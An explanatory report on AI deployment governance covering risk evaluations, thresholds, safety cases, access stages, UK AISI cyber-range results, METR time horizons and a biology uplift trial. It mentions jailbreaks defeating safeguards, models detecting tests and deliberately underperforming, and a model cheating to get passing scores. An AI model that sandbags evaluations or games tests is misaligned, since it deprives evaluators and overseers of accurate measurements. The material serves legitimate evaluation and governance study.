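# Technical governance of AI deployment: measuring risk, deciding on release, controlling access and verifying compliance

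## What technical governance of a deployed AI model consists of

Technical governance of AI deployment is the set of tests, thresholds, access restrictions and checks that developers and governments use to try to find out how dangerous an AI model is and to limit the harm it can do. It mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A frontier model that helps a programmer repair faulty software can often help an attacker exploit it, so the developer has to decide who may use the model, for what, and under whose supervision. Developers base these decisions on measurements that are often imprecise, because the methods are new, and that people outside the company have few ways to check.

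*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines the wider field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Governance here means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The definition leaves out most work on making models safer. For example, it covers a test that lets an auditor measure whether training has stopped a model from handing out attack code, but not the training method itself.

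Reuel and colleagues sort the field along two dimensions, capacities and targets. Capacities are what a regulator, auditor or developer needs to be able to do. There are six: assessment (evaluating systems and their effects on society), access (reaching a system or its data in order to study it), verification (checking claims about a system), security (protecting its components from theft, tampering and misuse), operationalization (turning goals and legal duties into concrete procedures) and ecosystem monitoring (following how the field as a whole changes). Targets are the parts of an AI system that the capacities apply to: data, compute (the hardware and computing resources), models and algorithms, and deployment. Verification applied to compute means proving which computation a data centre ran. Security applied to models means, above all, guarding the weights, the numbers that make up a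 trained model, because whoever holds them can run and alter it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the capacities can conflict. For example, each outsider given access to the weights adds another way they might leak.

### Four steps and an invented example

A deployment decision has four steps. The developer measures a risk, compares the result with a threshold, restricts access or adds safeguards, and lets others verify that it did so. For example, an invented company called Alder has a new model, Alder-3, that is good at finding flaws in software. This makes it useful to the engineers who defend a waterworks, but Alder worries that a beginner could use it to break into the waterworks' control network.

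Alder starts with a capability evaluation, which tests what a model is able to do. It builds twenty practice networks for Alder-3 to break into. With a plain instruction and one attempt at each, the model breaks into four. The testers then spend two weeks on elicitation, which means writing better prompts, connecting the model to standard hacking tools and allowing it more attempts. After this, it breaks into nine. A failed test may mean that the model lacks an ability or that nobody found the way to draw it out, so, as Reuel and colleagues conclude, tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm. Alder also runs a propensity evaluation, which measures what the model tends to do unprompted. It checks whether the model, when instructed to examine one network, also enters a neighbouring one that nobody mentioned.

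Practice networks leave open how much the model changes for real people. Alder therefore sets the same task to two groups of beginners, one with Alder-3 and one with only the search engines and software they already had. The difference in their results is the uplift. Marginal risk applies the same thought to a release: it is the risk that the release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a rival's model, free for anyone to download, already gets into eight of the twenty networks, Alder-3 adds little, however alarming nine looks by itself. (A string of developers who each reason this way can still raise the total a good deal.)

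Before testing, Alder wrote down a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. Its threshold was success on half the networks. Some rules instead use training compute, measured in total FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Compute is easier to measure than dangerous capability, but it is a rough proxy because small models with well-targeted training can outperform larger ones.

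A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. Alder can train Alder-3 to refuse requests for help with attacks. It can also add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. Users will look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting the model that get past these defences, so Alder also monitors accounts and bans offenders. The waterworks' engineers have a legitimate use for the capability that Alder is blocking, so Alder can set up trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get.

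For the last step, Alder brings in an external evaluator, a person or organization outside the company that tests the model or inspects the company's practices. The evaluator can repeat the tests and attack the safeguards, but it also needs to know that the model on Alder's servers is the one it tested. Part of that proof could come from attestation, in which the hardware produces a cryptographically signed statement about what software or model it is running.

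### Who does the testing and deciding

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models, run most of the tests and usually make the release decision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body without regulatory powers, tests frontier models and shares its findings with developers and other parts of government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. NIST's page on the centre describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how far models can carry out long tasks on their own.

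The British institute has far more funding than the American centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one, while an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts it at about eight to one. The Associated Press also reports that the American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

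### Five stages at which a model can do harm

Deployment happens in stages, and both who can access the model and the developer's ability to reverse a decision change from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Restrictions available | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Researchers and invited testers | Isolated networks, monitoring, limits on tools, guarded weights | It can stop a run or delete a model, but cannot undo a theft or damage outside the test |
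| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | Limited permissions, logs, human approval | It can withdraw permissions, but cannot undo actions already taken |
| Restricted release | Vetted users | Identity checks, contracts, limits by purpose | It can withdraw access, but not what users have learned |
| General release through a hosted service | Anyone with an account | Classifiers, rate limits, bans, blocked features | It can tighten every restriction or shut the service down |
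| Release of the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Changes made to the model beforehand, licence terms | Nothing, for copies that others already hold |

During testing, harm can come from the model's own actions, if it gets out of the practice network, or from a thief who copies the weights. Anthropic reports adopting more than 100 security controls to protect its model Claude Opus 4. One of them caps the rate at which data can leave the secure environment, which slows theft because the weights file is so large. If Alder-3's weights fill a terabyte and the cap is one megabyte a second, a thief needs over eleven days to copy them, and the unusual traffic may reveal the theft in that time.

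Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines it as deployment within the company that develops the system. For example, Alder's engineers might let Alder-3 write code for its successor, with wider permissions than any customer would get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says internal deployment is distinguished by this privileged access, different configurations and high-stakes uses. It also notes that outsiders lack visibility into internal deployment, whereas drug companies must send trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing. California, New York and the EU's code of practice require some reports on internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that rules in this area leave open which facts a developer should disclose, and proposes a list.

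Developers have several gated options between internal use and release on the open internet. They can widen access gradually and watch what happens at each step, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls staged release. They can also use trusted access, which requires authorization to use dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues treated such authorization as a hypothetical scheme, but by September 2026 OpenAI was limiting the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

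A hosted service gives the developer the most ways to correct problems at scale, because every request passes through the developer's computers. Reuel and colleagues list five kinds of correction: restrictions on particular users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and purposes of use, as well as complete shutdown. Shutdown is reversible, as the suspension and return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed, but it cuts off every business that has built on the model.

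An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), open weights allow private use, independent auditing, reproducible research and adaptation to neglected languages, but the developer can't monitor, limit, update or withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. Although each copy keeps the safeguards built into its weights, the second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open models resistant to misuse. Removing dangerous material from the training data appears to be a more robust safeguard.

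### Two arguments for a release

At each stage, the developer needs a reason to believe that the next one is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes adopting the safety case, a tool from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of an objective, arguments that the developer has met it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. One illustrative objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a thousand people below one in ten million. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The scope limits the case to a particular stage, so a case for offering Alder-3 as a hosted service does not cover releasing its weights.

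*Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four arguments that an AI system is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures prevent it from doing so, it behaves well despite being able to cause harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. For misuse by outsiders, the choice is mostly between the first two, with safeguards as the control measures.

An inability argument depends almost entirely on good capability evaluations. Suppose Alder-3 had broken into none of the twenty networks after thorough elicitation. A model with a true success rate above 14 per cent would score zero less than one time in twenty, so Alder could conclude that its model's success rate was well below the threshold of one half, provided that the practice networks resembled real ones and the elicitation was as good as an attacker's. Refusals would hide what the model can do, which is a good reason to test without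 them. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers frequently give the American centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

Once a model is capable of causing harm, the developer has to show how much work the safeguards create for an attacker and whether that is enough to deter people. More capability testing cannot show this. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one way to do it. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, whose members are paid for getting past the safeguards, records how long it takes to obtain useful answers. The developer then combines those times with estimates of how long a beginner would need to cause the harm and how much time beginners are willing to spend.

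As a much simplified example, suppose that each year 100 people would spend a month trying to break into a waterworks, ten of them would continue for six months, and one would continue for two years. Breaking in takes two years without Alder-3, so one person succeeds. With Alder-3 and no safeguards, it takes a month, so all 100 succeed. If safeguards add five months, ten succeed, nine more than without the release. Alder compares those nine extra break-ins with the ceiling it has set.

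The estimated risk can rise after release even if the model does not change. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a simple recipe that makes any harmful question work as if the safeguards were absent, the five months shrink to almost nothing and the added break-ins rise from nine to 99. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release, and require the developer to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the ceiling. Their case also depends on the red team being at least as competent and motivated as real attackers, and on the expert survey behind the estimates being sound.

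Both arguments are open to doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot exclude unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, though practitioners mostly believe they do. The argument for using them anyway is that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge.

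### When tests cannot rule a danger out

Alder-3 scored nine out of twenty, just below the threshold of ten. A model whose true success rate was exactly one half would score nine or lower about 41 per cent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that Alder-3 is below the threshold. Better elicitation might also raise the score by a network or two. Alder therefore cannot honestly make the inability argument, although it has not shown that the model is over the threshold either.

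A developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can make a precautionary designation and treat the model as if it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stronger protections, but launched it with them and kept the option of removing them if later tests were reassuring. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

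Using classifiers as a precaution adds computing costs and sometimes blocks legitimate work, such as the waterworks engineer's. A developer also keeps some discretion over how much doubt to accept. In a February 2026 note to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was difficult to rule out with confidence.

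Under the designation, Alder has to justify deploying Alder-3 with the red team's five months rather than the results from the twenty practice networks. This works while the model stays on Alder's servers. If Alder published the weights, people could run the model without the classifiers and account bans, which account for most of those five months.

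## Testing attack skill: the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network range

Alder's twenty practice networks have real counterparts called cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or AI systems can practise attacks without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones" and tested a series of frontier models on it during 2026.

Earlier tests mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each puzzle tests one skill in isolation. A real intruder has to string together dozens of steps across many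 machines, which can take human experts days or weeks.

### How the range works

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in first.

This is an agent evaluation, meaning that the model acts on a computer instead of answering questions. Software called a scaffold gives the model its goal, runs each command the model writes and returns the output so the model can choose its next command. This continues until the model finishes or uses up its budget, which AISI set at 100 million tokens (the fragments of words a model reads and writes) per attempt. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far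 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Because a model makes different choices each time, AISI usually gives it ten attempts.

AISI reports how many attempts reached the end and how many steps the model completed on average. The average is useful for comparing models that never finish, but it is hard to interpret because some steps are harder than others and they come in sequence. A model that gets stuck at step 12 never reaches step 13, even if it could have completed it. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its skill with the industrial ones. AISI also points out that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

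In a joint test with CAISI, its American counterpart, AISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed-weight models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Members of the public who use these models with the safeguards on would therefore get less help than the scores suggest.

The range is also easier than many real networks. It has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" that the attacker can already reach.

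### Results from April to December 2026

In April, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the range. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three successful attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged just under 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

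A month later, AISI had tested a newer saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. By the summer, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished The Last Ones, the best in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights, finished it in one of ten. It reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 had in April. By comparison, UK AISI and CAISI give 28.5 steps for the most capable American models.

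AISI meanwhile built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding one run cut short by an infrastructure problem, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI expects to test other developers' models later, so Zero Energy results cannot yet be used to compare these models with Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

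Zero Energy still lacks important protections that a defended company would have. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. A faulty router setting also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details.

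Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's security design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The second point seems more important for most organizations, whose networks contain old systems and may go unmonitored at night.

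It is much less clear how the models would fare against a competent security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious weaknesses across a range of targets but never succeeded against fully hardened ones. Astra was considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but hardly better at staying unnoticed, succeeding on 52 per cent of evasion tasks compared with Sol's 51 per cent. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of simulated networks, agents that faced defences set off decoys and left warning signs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include active defenders, and AISI plans to add them.

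### What ten attempts can establish

Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones is the share of attempts it would finish if AISI ran the test many thousands of times. Three successes in ten suggest a rate of 30 per cent, but quite different rates could easily have produced the same result. The standard measure of the plausible range, the exact 95 per cent interval, runs from about 7 per cent to about 65 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, three or more successes in ten would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, as would three or fewer if it were at the upper limit.

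| Model | Range | Complete runs | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | AISI, April |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | AISI, April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | AISI, May |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | AISI, May |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | UK AISI and CAISI, July |
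| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% | Mathur, December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | Mathur, December |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap heavily, but that does not rule out a real difference between them. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older one in three of ten. If the two were equally good, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but ten runs each on The Last Ones are only weak evidence of that.

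More runs would make comparisons between models more reliable. A tester needs about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At $85 each, the 84 attempts for two models would cost around $7,000, which is little compared with the cost of the decisions that depend on the result.

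Intervals this wide make it hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose Alder had set its threshold at finishing The Last Ones in half of all attempts. Three successes in ten and six in ten are both compatible with a true rate above or below one half. A model that truly finishes half the time will score three or lower in about one ten-attempt test out of six, and if Alder treated every such score as a pass, it would then release the model without the required safeguards.

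A more careful rule would treat the model as over the threshold until the upper end of its interval falls below the threshold. This is a precautionary designation with the amount of doubt fixed in advance. Ten attempts are too few for a strict version of the rule. If the threshold were one success in ten, a model exactly at the threshold would still fail all ten attempts 35 per cent of the time. Alder would need 29 failures in a row before the chance of such a model failing every attempt dropped below 5 per cent.

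The success rate may also be the wrong measure to use in a threshold. An attacker whose model succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. On a network with no defenders, failures have almost no consequences for the attacker, so the first complete run in April was arguably more important than the later rise from three to six. The rate matters more when there are defenders, because a failed attempt may alert them.

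These calculations cover only random variation between runs. All ten attempts take place on the same network, and a thousand more would not show how the model performs on a different one. *RangeFactory* (2026) addresses this by generating ranges automatically. Its AI agents chain known single weaknesses into longer attacks and check that each attack works. This produced 1,148 ranges built on 287 distinct attack chains. Frontier agents were much better at early break-ins than at continuing through several parts of a network. Each chain is shared by four ranges on average, so the ranges provide fewer than 1,148 independent tests, but far more than two hand-built networks do.

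### METR's time horizon

A count of completed runs applies to one range only. METR, the American nonprofit, uses a scale that covers many different tasks: how long each would take a skilled person. It runs a model on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often the model succeeds at each. Success tends to fall as the tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

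p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may need much less time, or more.

AISI applies the same idea to its shorter cyber tasks but requires 80 per cent reliability, which gives a shorter horizon (a quarter of the 50 per cent one if b is 1). It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resembled those in AISI's suite. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

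Time horizons are most useful for following a trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on one result. AISI also used METR's results to calculate that the horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024.

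The method stops working when models succeed at nearly everything in the suite. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it gave Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". To see why it gave no higher figure, suppose a suite's longest tasks take 16 hours and a model succeeds at nine in ten of them, which is odds of 9 to 1. The odds become even at 64 hours if they fall to a third each time the task length doubles, but at 144 hours if they only halve. No task in the suite is long enough to show which is right, so the estimated horizon depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

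AISI has the same difficulty. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June 2026, because it sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored. Counting these runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. There is a case for either choice, since the model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding a flaw in the test may itself take skill. If a developer set a threshold at 40 hours, for example, the scoring rule would determine whether the model had crossed it, so developers that use time horizons this way should choose the rule before they see the results.

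### Scores that are too low

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a score that is too low. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with a larger budget. A better scaffold or a human steering the agent might also help. AISI therefore presents its scores as minimums. It also publishes the average number of steps completed at each token budget, which shows that the average was still rising at the limit.

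On its shorter tasks, AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold. Using the same limit for every model makes results comparable over time, and without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. However, AISI finds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit probably understates the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, and therefore also understates the pace of progress.

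A score may also be too low because the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues raise for dangerous capabilities in general. This makes a low score weaker evidence of inability, but a high score is still good evidence of ability, because a model cannot take over a network without the skill to do so. Propensity evaluations are more exposed to this problem, since a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being watched. AISI is building more realistic ranges with active defences, which may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

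### Scores that are too high, and tests that wear out

Leaked test items push scores up, because a model that saw a problem and its solution during training may answer more from memory than from skill. The risk is greatest with public tests based on known weaknesses, such as ExploitBench, a set of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical weaknesses. The drop is consistent with heavy memorisation, but the new version could also be harder, and a company blog is weak evidence for the figure. Zero Energy offers some protection, since AISI ran it with the internet off and planted no attack route whose description could leak.

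Mistakes in the test can have the same effect as leaks. Because of the faulty router setting on Zero Energy, the 23 successful runs show what the two Astra models could do from inside the network, but not whether they could have got in from outside. AISI disclosed the fault and says future versions will correct it.

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for their results to distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on two of Irregular's groups of tasks, so a better model could not score higher on them. On The Last Ones, the completion rate reached seven in ten within a few months of the first complete run. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. For the next version, AISI plans stronger isolation between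 the parts of the network and two starting points, one inside the network and one outside.

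## Testing help to novices: a randomized laboratory trial in biology

AISI's ranges test what a model can do by itself. In biology, the main worry is that a model will help a person, who must still do the laboratory work by hand. Many laboratory skills are tacit: people learn them more from practice and demonstration than from text. A model can therefore answer many virology questions correctly without making a beginner much better at laboratory work, so measuring uplift requires beginners as participants, as in Alder's invented test.

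*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind. In this randomized controlled trial, the researchers chose by lot which participants could use language models, so that the two groups would differ in talent or motivation only by chance. Earlier laboratory studies, such as the one in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, 2025), were much smaller or shorter.

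### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. They told participants the goal of each task but not the method, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

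The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The second group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read online forums but not post questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment.

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome, or primary endpoint, in advance, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards. This outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers relaxed the standard for virus production after the trial, but before they learned who was in which group.

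### Results

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. If models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to the group with models would occur by chance about 76 per cent of the time.

The group with models did better on most of the individual tasks. The percentages below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report for each task.

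| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

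The difference between the groups came closest to significance in cell culture, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without, a significant difference by the usual standard. But leaving out the people who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one apparently significant result is not very surprising.

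Many people who failed a task still completed part of it. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because the same people were counted at every step and nobody could complete a late step without the earlier ones. They do suggest that models helped beginners to get started.

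Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allows for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5 per cent probability that AI models help at least a little. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered result because the researchers chose it after seeing how few participants had finished.

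### How easily the trial could miss a real effect

If models doubled the success rate on the core sequence, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the exact test that Hong and colleagues used would detect the difference only about 29 per cent of the time with groups of 76 and 77. A common approximation gives 39 per cent. They calculated a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Given five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 for a significant result, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

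The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. They assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models would finish, so that about 75 people in each group would be enough. Experts and experienced forecasters also predicted rates that were too high, at 12 and 27 per cent. When so few participants succeed, one or two lucky ones can change the result, as Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The trial would have needed between 250 and 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate.

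This is why "no significant difference" is weak evidence of "no uplift". A trial of this size would usually miss a doubling of the success rate, so a non-significant result is common whether or not models double it. The interval is more informative. It ranges from a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate. At the upper limit, models would add about seven successes per hundred novices.

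The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, such as fivefold uplift, which is well outside its interval. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future study were to find fivefold uplift. If Alder's threshold were a fivefold increase, rather than a twofold one, the trial would support an inability argument for the models it covered, at least for people working in similar conditions.

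### Why the models helped so little

Models often gave bad advice. They could explain routine procedures such as cell culture, but for molecular cloning they frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the answers often looked plausible but were wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire. This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle.

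The participants may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. About 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model identify what had gone wrong. But neither heavier use of models nor uploading more images predicted success in cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial could overstate or understate the help a real attacker would get. A determined person could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and learn to question the model better, which would make the trial's estimate too low. But the trial also supplied a working laboratory and simplified some tasks, which could make the estimate too high. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra points out that an attacker would also have to obtain materials, turn the agent into a weapon and release it. She considers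 the risk along this whole path very hard to test, so evaluators rely on snapshots of parts of it.

### Question sets and expert red-teaming

Most evaluators use cheaper methods, mainly sets of questions written by experts. The best-known example in biology is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists scored 22.1 per cent on average in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, scored 43.8 per cent. Readers could easily have expected large gains in the laboratory from these scores.

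Beginners often can't make use of the information a model can provide, because they may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Hindustan Times reports that novices using models scored 28 per cent on the virology test, roughly half the 55 to 61 per cent that recent models scored without a human.

Even large gains on computer-based tasks may not carry over to laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on several sets of biology questions and coding tasks. Models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9), raising accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. The exception was a test of longer virology tasks, where novices with models did no better than those without. This fits the laboratory result, but one test is not enough to show that the tasks' length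 explains the lack of improvement.

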